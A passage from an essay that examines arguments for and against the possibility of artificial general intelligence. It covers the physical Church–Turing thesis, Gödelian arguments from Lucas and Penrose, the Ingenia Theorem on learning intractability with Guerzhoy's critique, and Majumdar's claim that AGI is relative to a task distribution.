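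In classical physics, a Turing machine can't meet this standard. A pendulum can hang at any angle within a range, and there are more angles in that range than finite strings of symbols to describe them. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer, whose states can also vary continuously. It could do some tasks faster than any ordinary computer, but it couldn't compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't. Arrighi and Dowek (2011) point out in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* that a person with pencil and paper could work out its behavior by multiplying tables of numbers, though very inefficiently.

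Another version of the thesis concerns ordinary computers and allows approximation. It states that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Copeland calls it the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, because Stephen Wolfram published a similar idea in the same year as Deutsch.

Deutsch applied the principle to AGI in an essay, of which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published a shortened version. He wrote that AGI "must be possible" because of the universality of computation. His argument amounts to this:

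- U1. The brain is a finite physical system.
- U2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.
- U3. A close enough simulation of a generally intelligent brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would be generally intelligent.
- U4. Therefore a universal computer could be generally intelligent, given enough time and memory.

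U3 is true almost by definition if we judge intelligence by performance. U4 is a limited conclusion, because no real computer has unlimited time and memory. Deutsch himself thought in 2012 that sixty years of research had made no progress towards AGI, and that people still lacked a philosophical idea needed to build it.

Most of the dispute is about U2. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that universality "follows from the known laws of physics". He wrote that he had "proved it" in the 1980s in the longer version of the essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. In the 1985 paper, he more cautiously called the principle empirical and compared it to the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, but physicists would have to give it up if a theory that contradicted it kept passing its tests. He also wrote that there was no reason, before looking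 at the physics, to expect nature to respect the limits of Turing machines. According to Copeland, Deutsch asserted without proof that his quantum computer could simulate every finite system, and the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis is still an open question.

### The Church–Turing fallacy

Some people argue for U4 without appealing to physics. They argue that because the mind follows rules, or because science can explain it, the Church–Turing thesis implies that a computer can simulate it. Copeland named this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. In the blog post *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines it as supposing that the thesis, or some other idea of Church and Turing, implies that the mind can be explained computationally.

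Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a standard digital computer with the right program and enough time and memory "can compute any rule-governed input–output function". But the halting problem defines a rule-governed function that no such computer can compute for every input. Even John Searle thought Church's thesis trivially implied that a computer could simulate the brain.

Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined several attempts to make the argument work. One was the mathematician John von Neumann's 1951 argument that a network of simple artificial nerve cells could carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. If "described" means set out as step-by-step instructions for a calculation, the claim is true, but it applies to the brain only if the brain's activity is already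 a calculation of that kind. If "described" has a wider meaning, the halting problem is again a counterexample.

Daniel Dennett's version starts from a sensible demand on psychology. A theory can't explain intelligence by relying on a smaller intelligent agent inside the head, so the most basic parts it describes must do jobs that require no intelligence. Dennett concluded that "any fool" could do those jobs, and therefore that a Turing machine could. Piccinini replies that a part can lack intelligence without following instructions. A stomach, for example, digests food without carrying out a procedure. Dennett's conclusion therefore follows only for theories that already describe the mind as a set of procedures.

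Piccinini distinguishes two physical versions of the Church-Turing thesis. The modest version is that Turing machines can compute whatever physical computing machines can. He finds it plausible, but it leaves open whether brains are computing machines. The bold version is that Turing machines can compute the outputs of every physical system, including stomachs and storms. This version would cover brains, but a truly random process would refute it, and it is hard to state precisely for quantities that vary continuously.

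| Thesis | What a Turing machine can do | Standing | Does it apply to brains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing | Any calculation a person can do by rote | Very widely accepted | Only if thinking is calculation by rote |
| Modest physical | Whatever a physical computing machine can compute | Plausible but unproved | Only if brains compute |
| Bold physical | Compute the exact outputs of any physical system | False if anything is truly random | Yes |
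| Deutsch–Wolfram | Simulate any finite physical system to a chosen accuracy | Open | Yes |

Piccinini also objects that the bold version would make the computational theory of mind trivial. Psychologists who say that the brain computes want to explain what is special about it, and they can't do so with a claim that is equally true of the weather. This is a good objection to using physics to support a theory of how minds work, but it doesn't affect Deutsch's argument, which requires only that a computer could produce the same results as the brain.

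### Is physics computable?

Robin Gandy showed in 1980 that certain general assumptions about physics would guarantee that a system is computable. Arrighi and Dowek present a version of his theorem with five assumptions: the laws of physics are the same everywhere, they are the same at all times, a region of limited size can be in only finitely many states, influences travel at a limited speed, and everything outside some finite region is blank at the start.

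To prove the theorem, we divide space into equal cubes. Each cube has the same finite list of possible states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of nearby cubes. Because the laws never vary, a single finite table gives the next state for every combination. A computer can store this table and apply it to one cube after another for any length of time.

Each assumption is necessary. If the laws could change with time, for instance, they might make a light flash at the *n*th second if and only if the *n*th computer program eventually stops. Anyone watching the light could then solve the halting problem.

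Quantum theory conflicts with the third assumption, since even its simplest system, the qubit, has infinitely many possible states. Arrighi and Dowek instead required that measuring a finite region have only finitely many possible outcomes. They also had to restrict the numbers that describe the region's state, because a single number with endless decimals could contain the answers to the halting problem, one digit for each program. With these changes, they proved a quantum version of the theorem. But textbook quantum theory doesn't include these restrictions, and Michael Nielsen pointed out that its general rules permit an operation that would solve the halting problem. *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) treats the question of which numbers quantum theory needs as one for physicists.

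Copeland describes another loophole, this one in general relativity. Itamar Pitowsky discussed it in a 1987 lecture, and István Németi and his colleagues later worked on it. Gravity affects how fast clocks run. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, such as those for certain rotating black holes, a computer could have endless time to work while only a finite time passed for the person waiting for its answer. Piccinini sees little reason to think that brains can use anything so exotic.

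Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a more ordinary-looking example in 1981, using the standard equation for waves in three dimensions, such as sound waves. They described a starting wave that a computer could calculate to any accuracy, but which would develop into a wave that no computer could calculate. When a wave converges on a point, its height there depends partly on how steep the wave was at the start. Very small ripples packed closely together hardly change a wave's height, but they can change its steepness a great deal. By adding infinitely many ever finer ripples, Pour-El and Richards made the starting wave's height computable and its steepness uncomputable.

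Copeland considers it an open question whether such a starting wave is physically possible. In brain tissue it almost certainly isn't, because no ripple can be much finer than the atoms that carry it, and the random motion of heat would obscure the ripples well before they became that fine. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that the mathematical problem also disappears if the starting wave is smooth enough and its description includes its steepness.

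### Undecidable questions about a system

Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf found a different kind of limit in 2015. Some materials have a "spectral gap", a definite jump between their lowest energy and the next one up. In others, the energy can rise by arbitrarily small amounts. Cubitt and his colleagues designed model materials in which the forces between particles encode a computer program, and whether the program ever stops determines whether the material has a gap. No general method can determine whether a given program stops, so none can determine from the forces whether such a material has a gap.

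The result doesn't make the particles impossible to simulate. Copeland distinguishes the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis from a much stronger one, that a computer can work out every physical fact about every system. The spectral gap result might refute the stronger thesis without affecting the weaker one. The proof concerns an idealised, infinite material, whereas a brain is finite, and the energies of any finite block of the material are computable. Cubitt also said the models were somewhat artificial, and that nobody yet knew whether the result extended to more natural ones.

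Gödel's incompleteness theorem and related results about undecidability show that any sufficiently powerful set of axioms leaves some truths unprovable. In 2025 the physicist Mir Faizal and his colleagues inferred from these results that no algorithm could capture everything true about the universe, and therefore that the universe couldn't be a computer simulation. If they were right, U2 would probably be false of the universe as a whole, and perhaps of brains.

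But a simulation doesn't have to prove every truth about the thing it simulates. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, each square on a grid is either alive or dead. A square's next state depends only on whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are. A simple program can therefore run the game on a laptop, even though no program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. To show that a universe can't be simulated, Faizal and his colleagues would need to find a process whose next step is uncomputable, and undecidable questions about the distant future don't establish that there is one.

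### A noisy and continuous brain

In his 1950 paper, Turing accepted that the nervous system isn't a digital machine, because its signals vary continuously and a small error in the size of one impulse may make a large difference to the next. But he argued that this needn't matter in a conversation. His example was the differential analyser, a computer of his day that solved equations using continuously turning shafts and wheels. If someone asked it for the value of π, it would give a slightly inaccurate answer. A digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The questioner would find it very hard to tell which machine had answered.

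Turing's reply works for any continuous system whose finest details don't affect what it does. Most proposals for an uncomputable brain depend on such details. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1994 that an idealised neural network could compute things a Turing machine can't if the strengths of its connections were numbers with unlimited precision. The endless digits of one connection's strength could then encode the answers to the halting problem. But the connections between living nerve cells are noisy, and many signals fail to get across. If noise hides everything after the third digit, the later digits can't reliably affect what the brain does, and any number cut off after three digits is computable.

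Piccinini raises two other problems for simulation. A chaotic system is so sensitive to its starting state that a tiny error soon makes the simulation diverge from the original, and nobody can predict a truly random process. He concludes that it is "far from true" that computers can approximate every physical system by any demanding standard. He is probably right about brains if the simulation has to match what a particular person will do on a given day.

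An AGI that simulated your brain wouldn't have to predict exactly what you will do. It would be enough for it to behave as you might have behaved. No computer can predict the next roll of a real pair of dice, but people play backgammon online with simulated dice and the game is just as good. If a little random noise in your brain had gone differently this morning, you might have chosen another breakfast, but you wouldn't have become less intelligent.

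The known examples of uncomputable physics depend on infinite precision, infinite size or extreme gravity, and the brain has none of these. This doesn't prove that the brain is computable. But someone who thinks it is a hypercomputer has to suppose that it uses a process nobody has yet identified, as Penrose does in his quantum theory of the brain. The argument from noise doesn't rule out such a process if the process can survive noise.

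### Landgrebe and Smith's objections

Landgrebe and Smith made three objections to Deutsch's argument in October 2026. The first is that his principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that modern physics provides only very incomplete models of nature, and that these models mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. They are right that the principle is unproved, so U4 isn't certain. But they don't identify any process in the brain that a computer couldn't simulate.

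The second objection is that nobody knows enough to simulate a brain from the laws of quantum mechanics. A simulation would need the equation governing roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, the exact starting state of those particles, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody has such a model or could make the measurements it requires.

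This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but U4 requires only that a suitable program exists. Although Landgrebe and Smith call AGI "mathematically impossible", they don't claim that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable once known, so they are denying only that AGI is feasible.

Even as an argument about feasibility, the objection needs the further premise that a simplified model of the brain would be inadequate. Aircraft designers calculate how air flows over a wing from averages such as pressure and speed, without knowing the position of any of the more than 10<sup>19</sup> molecules in each cubic centimetre. Perhaps engineers could describe a brain in the same way, by the activity of its cells. They also wouldn't need the exact state of anyone's brain if they could simulate a young one and teach it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that no such simplified model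 would be adequate for a complex system, and they support this with a separate argument about "non-ergodic" processes, whose past is a poor guide to their future.

Landgrebe and Smith's last objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain "would reproduce one trajectory", meaning one particular course of events, and wouldn't be a model that could predict what happens in an open and changing environment. But unlike a recording, a simulated brain would respond to whatever reached its senses, and with different inputs it would follow a different course. It wouldn't need to forecast the world any better than people do. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, an ability they call intelligence, and an exact simulation would have the same ability.

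### A table of every conversation

One can also show that conversation is computable without assuming anything about the physics of the brain. If a conversation is limited to 1,000 characters across both sides, and the alphabet has 100 characters, including capitals, punctuation and spaces, then only finitely many conversations are possible. Someone could in principle write a table that lists every possible unfinished conversation in one column and an excellent next reply in the other. A computer with this table would only have to look up the right row to reply. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981 to argue that something could converse intelligently without having any intelligence.

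The argument holds however people come up with their replies. If the brain were a hypercomputer, or if an immaterial soul did all the thinking, a person's replies within the limit would still form a finite list, and a computer could print them from the list. The same is true of longer limits, including a lifetime of conversation, and of pictures and sounds recorded at a fixed level of detail. So even if the brain were uncomputable, it would be logically possible for a computer to give the same answers on any bounded task.

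The table would be too large to build, however. If each character is one of 100, there are 100<sup>1,000</sup>, or 10<sup>2,000</sup>, possible inputs of 1,000 characters, and each needs its own row. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so it could not hold the table even if every atom stored a row. The table is therefore almost no evidence about whether anyone could build an AGI, and the question becomes how much computing power a smaller program would need.

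Small programs can replace many enormous tables. A table for adding any two twenty-digit numbers would need about 10<sup>40</sup> rows, but a child can learn the method in a few lessons. Most possible tables have no such short method. A table that answers each of 10<sup>2,000</sup> questions with an arbitrary "yes" or "no" usually has no pattern, and there are far more such tables than there are programs that could fit in the universe.

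A small program can also take too long. Consider the halting problem for programs of exactly 1,000 characters. If we knew how many of these programs eventually stop, a number with at most 2,001 digits, we could replace the whole table of answers with a short procedure. We would run all the programs side by side until that many had stopped, and we would then know that the others never would. But the slowest of those that stop would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. A hypercomputing brain could therefore still do things that a digital computer can't do in practice. Its answers to bounded questions would be computable, but computing them might take more time or memory than anyone could have.

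The universal approximation theorem gives a similar guarantee for neural networks. It shows that a large enough network can match any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith accept that what a network can represent "is not the bottleneck", but they point out that the theorem doesn't show that training on a finite amount of data would find the right network.

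The brain is the best reason to think that the table for human conversation can be compressed. It fits inside a skull and usually produces a reply within seconds. If a computer could simulate whatever the brain does without an enormous loss of speed, a manageable program would exist. The general version of this assumption is the extended Church–Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computing device with at most a polynomial increase in time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers still disagree about whether quantum computers refute the thesis, since ordinary computers may need exponentially longer to do some of the same work.

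The amount of computation needed therefore depends on the level of detail. An exact description of 300 quantum particles with two states each can require 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No ordinary computer could simulate all 10<sup>26</sup> particles of a brain in that way. If simulating the cells' electrical and chemical signals is enough, the calculation is far smaller, and a machine that reached the same answers by other methods might need even less computation. But a small program could exist without anyone being able to find it, and some computer scientists have tried to prove that finding one by machine learning is intractable.

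## Mathematical arguments that AGI is impossible or out of reach

Stephen Smale's list of problems for the twenty-first century ends with the question "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" According to *The limit of human intelligence*, Smale mentioned the physicist Roger Penrose's attempt to derive limits on AI from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If Penrose is right, no digital computer can do everything that mathematicians do, however much time and memory it has. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that a program for human-level intelligence could exist, but they have since published a theorem to argue that nobody could find one by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

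### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated so exactly that a program can check whether a supposed proof follows them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

A version of the proof that uses computer programs is easier to follow than Gödel's own. Call the formal system F, and suppose it can prove simple facts about what programs do. (These count as facts about whole numbers, because a program is a string of symbols and any such string can be coded as a number.) Let D be a program that searches the proofs in F, shortest first, for a proof that D itself never stops. If D finds one, it stops, and otherwise it keeps looking. A program can refer to itself in this way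 because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text.

If F contained a proof that D never stops, D would eventually find it and stop. F could then also prove that D stops, by going through D's steps one at a time, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no such proof, D searches forever, and "D never stops" is a true statement that F can't prove.

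Mathematicians could add this statement to F as a new axiom to get a stronger system, but a new program that searched that system's proofs would provide another truth that the system couldn't prove.

### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that people aren't machines. Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs:

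- G1. Suppose that a program could reproduce a person's mathematical ability. Then some formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that the person can establish.
- G2. F is consistent.
- G3. So F can't prove that its program D never stops.
- G4. The person can follow the reasoning about D, and so can see that D never stops.
- G5. So the person can establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts G1.

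The argument doesn't depend on which system F is. Lucas posed it as a challenge to anyone who claims that a particular machine is a model of his mind. He said he would find a truth that the machine can't prove, and if they improved the machine, he would find another that the new version can't prove.

The main reply is that G4 doesn't follow. The reasoning about D shows only that D never stops *if F is consistent*, and F can prove this too. To know more than F can prove, the person must also know that F is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that F can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960.

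Mathematicians have good reasons to think that some textbook systems are consistent. But the F in G1 describes everything a person could ever establish in mathematics, and it might be as long and as hard to read as a complete description of a brain. Nobody could examine such a system and see that it never leads to a contradiction. Even short systems have fooled experts. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from six basic laws, and in June 1902, when the second volume of his work was with the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the laws led to a contradiction.

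Each of us may therefore be equivalent to some formal system but unable to know that the system is consistent. Gödel allowed for this. He said in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that the mind can never solve. He favoured the first possibility but didn't claim that his theorem proved it.

Penrose's 1994 book includes another version, which tries to avoid inspecting F. Imagine a mathematician who is certain that her methods lead only to truths, and who supposes that she is F. She can infer that F, together with the statement "I am F", leads only to truths. This enlarged system is therefore consistent, so the program that searches its proofs never stops. But the enlarged system can't prove that the program never stops, although she has just worked it out from the same assumptions. Penrose concluded that she can't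 be F.

David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction in Penrose's argument comes from the mathematician's certainty about her own methods. Any reasoner, human or machine, who is certain of never making a mistake can derive a contradiction from that certainty. Mathematicians should therefore give up the certainty, but Penrose's argument depends on it.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had already seen that such arguments assume too much about machines. In a 1947 lecture he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove. A program that guesses and corrects some of its mistakes can print "D never stops" when the reasons for it are strong enough, though it will sometimes be wrong. Mathematicians work in a similar way. In his 1950 paper Turing added that people had asserted without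 proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He wrote that someone might outdo one particular machine, but not all machines at once.

Lucas answered that an inconsistent machine would be useless as a model of the mind. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves even that 2 + 2 = 5. He said that people contradict themselves only by mistake and correct themselves when they notice. But a program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction, and it need not draw every conclusion that its claims imply.

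In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed how little such limits may matter with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted it, so it is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so without difficulty. This is a real limit on Lucas, but nobody would think less of his intelligence because of it.

People have since applied Gödel's theorem to language models. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) considers the objection that a model could get past the theorem's limit by learning. It replies that training changes the numbers inside the model, which makes it a new system with its own undecidable statement, so the result is "a perpetual regress of incompleteness". Even if this is right, the same would be true of a student with a computable mind after every lecture. Each new system may still be able to prove much more than the last,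 and AI systems did not need to escape Gödel's theorem to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

To rule out AGI this way, a critic would have to find a mathematical task that people can do and no computer can. Deciding whether the program D for your own F ever stops isn't such a task, because no person can do it either.

Penrose is also a physicalist, so even if his argument worked, people might still build an AGI that used the same physics as the brain, as Chalmers pointed out. Penrose expects a future theory combining quantum mechanics with gravity to describe the process behind mathematical understanding. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed where in the brain this process occurs. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that on Penrose's view human thought could still be a kind of computation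 that Turing machines can't perform.

### Flying pigs

A computable task can still be out of reach because it would take too long. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an argument of this kind about common sense. When someone learns a new fact, almost any of their other beliefs might need to change. If you hear that the bridge is closed, you may have to revise your route, your arrival time and your plan to buy bread on the way, while most of your other beliefs stay the same. Working out exactly which beliefs to revise is a form of the frame problem, and it is intractable in general. But as Guerzhoy observes, nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. A machine would only need to revise its beliefs about as well as people do.

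The theorem of van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, is harder to escape in this way, because they set an extremely low standard for an acceptable approximation. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do is possible in principle. They deny that it is feasible to find such a program, or even a rough approximation, by training a system on examples.

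They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, with no errors or gaps, and can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Each example pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it. A string of *n* zeros and ones describes the situation, so *n* measures how complicated it is, and a shorter or longer string describes the behaviour. Dr Ingenia's computer has room for a program of length *K*. Her problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* that fits and satisfies:

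Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The left side is the probability that, in a randomly chosen situation, the program does one of the things a person might do there. Those things make up the set *B<sub>s</sub>*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and the bars mean "the number of". If people might do two of eight possible things, a program that chose at random would look human a quarter of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat that by *ε*(*n*), which can be tiny as long as it is "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed power *d* it is at least 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* once *n* is large. With *d* = 1 and *n* = 100, for example, a score of 26% would do. Her method can also fail most of the time, provided its probability of success, *δ*(*n*), is non-negligible too.

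### The proof

The proof compares AI-by-Learning with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that has nothing to do with people. Someone supplies random examples, each of which is a string of *n* zeros and ones with a label that is either 0 or 1. They also give a size limit, *k*, and promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of size at most *k* always gives the right label.
- No program of size at most *k* gives the right label with a probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* is *n*<sup>1−*c*</sup> and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

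With *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.5, *m* is 10, so in the second case no program of the permitted size is right more than about 50.1% of the time. The problem is to find out which case holds.

It can be hard to tell a perfect pattern from almost no pattern, because finding the pattern could mean searching through about 2<sup>*k*</sup> programs. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as completing a very large sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

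Suppose, however, that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the examples to the learning method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour.
2. Test the program that the method produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If its score is clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

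If a perfect program exists, the learning method has something to find, and at least one of the repeated attempts will very probably beat chance. In the other case, no program of the permitted size can beat chance by a noticeable margin, so none of the attempts will. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Since that is supposedly impossible, van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

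They conclude from it that a learning method might cope with very simple situations but would need an astronomical amount of time and data at human levels of complexity. Any system that engineers build in the next few decades, they say, will be at most a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but behaves very differently in rigorous ones. They argue that building a mind one ability at a time won't help either, because a fast way of making the parts and putting them together would be a fast way of making the whole. On this view, AGI is like Fodor's flying pigs, which no law forbids but which we shouldn't expect to see.

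### Whose behaviour is it?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the story and the proof. Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour in the story, but in step 1 of the procedure they come from Perfect-vs-Chance and could follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method that learns well from human behaviour might learn nothing from these examples, so the procedure would fail. The proof works only if the method has to succeed whatever the source of the examples, and the original paper's appendix does require it to learn "regardless of the distribution".

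With that requirement, the theorem shows that no fast method can learn every pattern an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known this in general terms since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Cryptographers design functions whose output is easy to compute but looks random to anyone trying to work backwards, and nobody expects machine learning to break them all.

Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people given half a sentence usually continue it grammatically. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about AGI would have to show that this particular kind of data is hard to learn from, which van Rooij and her colleagues haven't done.

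He compares their reasoning to a mistake about another NP-hard problem, satisfiability. Suppose a couple must divide their wedding guests between a red room and a blue room, subject to a list of conditions. If each condition names three guests, such as "Ann is in red, or Bob is in blue, or Carol is in red", no known method is fast for every list, but if each names only two, there is a fast method that always works. Someone who knows only that the general problem is NP-hard can't tell whether the guests at a particular wedding will be hard to divide.

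To show that something must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the argument with "image recognition in ImageNet". ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so it works just as well after the change and seems to show that no computer could feasibly learn to label the photographs. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do it with considerable success in 2012. The same substitution would also "prove" that a computer can't learn the trivial task of telling dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness.

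Language models provide a more direct counterexample, because their training closely resembles Dr Ingenia's problem. The situation is a passage someone wrote, and the behaviour is the next word. A program that picked words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would hardly ever choose one that a person might have written. Language models choose such a word most of the time, and longer passages, which correspond to a larger *n*, usually help them. This easily beats the standard of "slightly better than chance" that the theorem supposedly puts out of reach, though it isn't general intelligence. Either the theorem doesn't apply to this kind of human behaviour, or practical sizes of *n* are too small for it to matter.

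The second possibility is a weakness in any argument of this type. Intractability concerns how fast the work grows as problems get bigger, so it doesn't determine how long a problem of any given size will take. Programs that check chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of conditions. And people deal only with situations that fit within a human memory and lifetime.

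### Could someone repair the proof?

A better proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, and Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can provide one. Rapaport saw the same difficulty in any attempt to prove that cognition is uncomputable.

One way around it would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For instance, people can follow almost any instructions, including those for encrypting a message. A computer that saw only the messages and their encrypted versions might never learn to encrypt messages itself. But people usually do such work with pen and paper, and the task may become much easier to learn if the examples include their intermediate steps. If the code depends on a secret key that the examples leave out, no human or machine could learn it from them, and we would learn nothing interesting about intelligence from the failure.

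A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions a learning method starts with. The 2012 ImageNet network applied the same small detectors to every part of a picture, so it didn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. The assumption that the same features can appear anywhere suits photographs but would be useless for many other kinds of data. A method with the right assumptions about human behaviour might learn quickly even if a method with no assumptions would take impossibly long.

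Children are evidence that such assumptions exist. They learn to talk and behave like the people around them from a few years of examples, using brains that evolved for the task. This doesn't show that engineers can find equally good assumptions for a machine. Guerzhoy allows that we may never find them, though he knows of no proof that we can't.

He argues that the theorem by van Rooij and her colleagues leaves the question of whether AGI is possible as open as it was before. He doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is feasible or that learning from human behaviour is tractable, and he takes no position on whether their proof can be repaired. He agrees with them that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

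In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from the history of life. If it is intractable for any physical process to produce creatures that use language as people do, then something intractable has already happened on Earth, where people evolved. In that case, either an exponentially unlikely event occurred or the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution is false. He would sooner doubt the assumption, which nobody has proved.

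This dilemma is a smaller problem for van Rooij than it seems. Because of the observation selection effect, a very unlikely event in our own past is hard to rule out. Evolution also differs from Dr Ingenia's task because it didn't have to match the behaviour of an existing species. The objection about arbitrary data weakens the theorem far more.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. That June, van Rooij and Guest repeated their result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without mentioning the reply. They wrote that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, AI companies "won't even be able to get close". Neither text explains why human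 behaviour should be as hard to learn from as the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. Until somebody does, the theorem is very little evidence that AGI is infeasible.

### General at what?

The importance of inductive bias also creates a problem for people who say that AGI is possible. If a machine has to predict the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and every string is equally likely, no method can be right more than half the time on average. The "no free lunch" theorems extend this to learning in general, showing that all methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem. One method can be better than another only on some selection of problems, such as those our world happens to contain.

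Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that it makes no sense to call a system an AGI without further details. One must specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use, including time, memory and practice. Majumdar then sets nine conditions for AGI, among them breadth, learning new tasks, combining skills and knowing how likely one is to be right. The condition for breadth is:

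Pr[score on a random task ≥ *θ*] ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *θ* is the pass mark and *δ* is the proportion of tasks the system may fail. (This *δ* is unrelated to Dr Ingenia's.) With *θ* at 70% and *δ* at 0.05, the system must score at least 70% on at least 95% of the tasks, weighted by how often they come up.

It is easy to prove that whether a system passes a test can depend on the choice of tasks. A system that translates well but plans journeys badly can pass a test made up only of translations, but it fails one made up only of journey planning. Majumdar shows that the same is true of any system that does better on some tasks than on others, which includes every person.

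He also argues that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can make an AGI stop being one. His proof takes a task that the system fails and makes it more common. But the change has to be larger than *δ*, the allowed failure rate. If the system may fail 5% of the time, more than 5% of the weight has to move to the task it can't do. A system that comfortably passes the test can therefore survive small changes.

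These results count against some versions of the claim that AGI is possible. If "general" means able to solve any problem, AGI is impossible because no program solves the halting problem. If it means able to learn anything from examples, the no free lunch theorems rule it out. Majumdar says that strong claims about AGI with no stated tasks or resources are "not false but undefined". For the same reason, he calls it a category error to predict the year when AGI will arrive.

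A claim that states its terms avoids the objection. An electric car's range depends on its speed, its load and the weather, so "this car has a range of 300 miles" is incomplete without a standard test, but cars with that range still exist. Similarly, someone can claim that a machine could match the median adult on the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose to test, within the same time limits. That claim is defined well enough to be true or false, and a forecaster could estimate when a machine will meet it.

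Similarly, argument B's premise that the brain is generally intelligent can only mean that brains are good at the wide range of tasks people face, not at every conceivable task. An AGI doesn't need to be more general than that.

Majumdar also argues that no program can certify in every case whether a system is an AGI, and that a system can't reliably certify itself or its improved successors. He infers this from Rice's theorem, a relative of Turing's result on the halting problem. The theorem shows that no program can examine any other program and always determine whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless every program has the property or none does. Majumdar's result requires an unlimited range of tasks, because testers could run a system on every task in a finite list with a time limit for each. Even then, it rules out only a perfect test for all possible systems. An AGI could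 exist without such a test, just as good doctors exist although universities can't perfectly certify that someone will be a good doctor in every situation.

Majumdar's definition assumes that tasks occur with fixed probabilities, so that a system's past results are a guide to its future ones. Landgrebe and Smith base their main argument against AGI on the claim that ordinary life is not like this.

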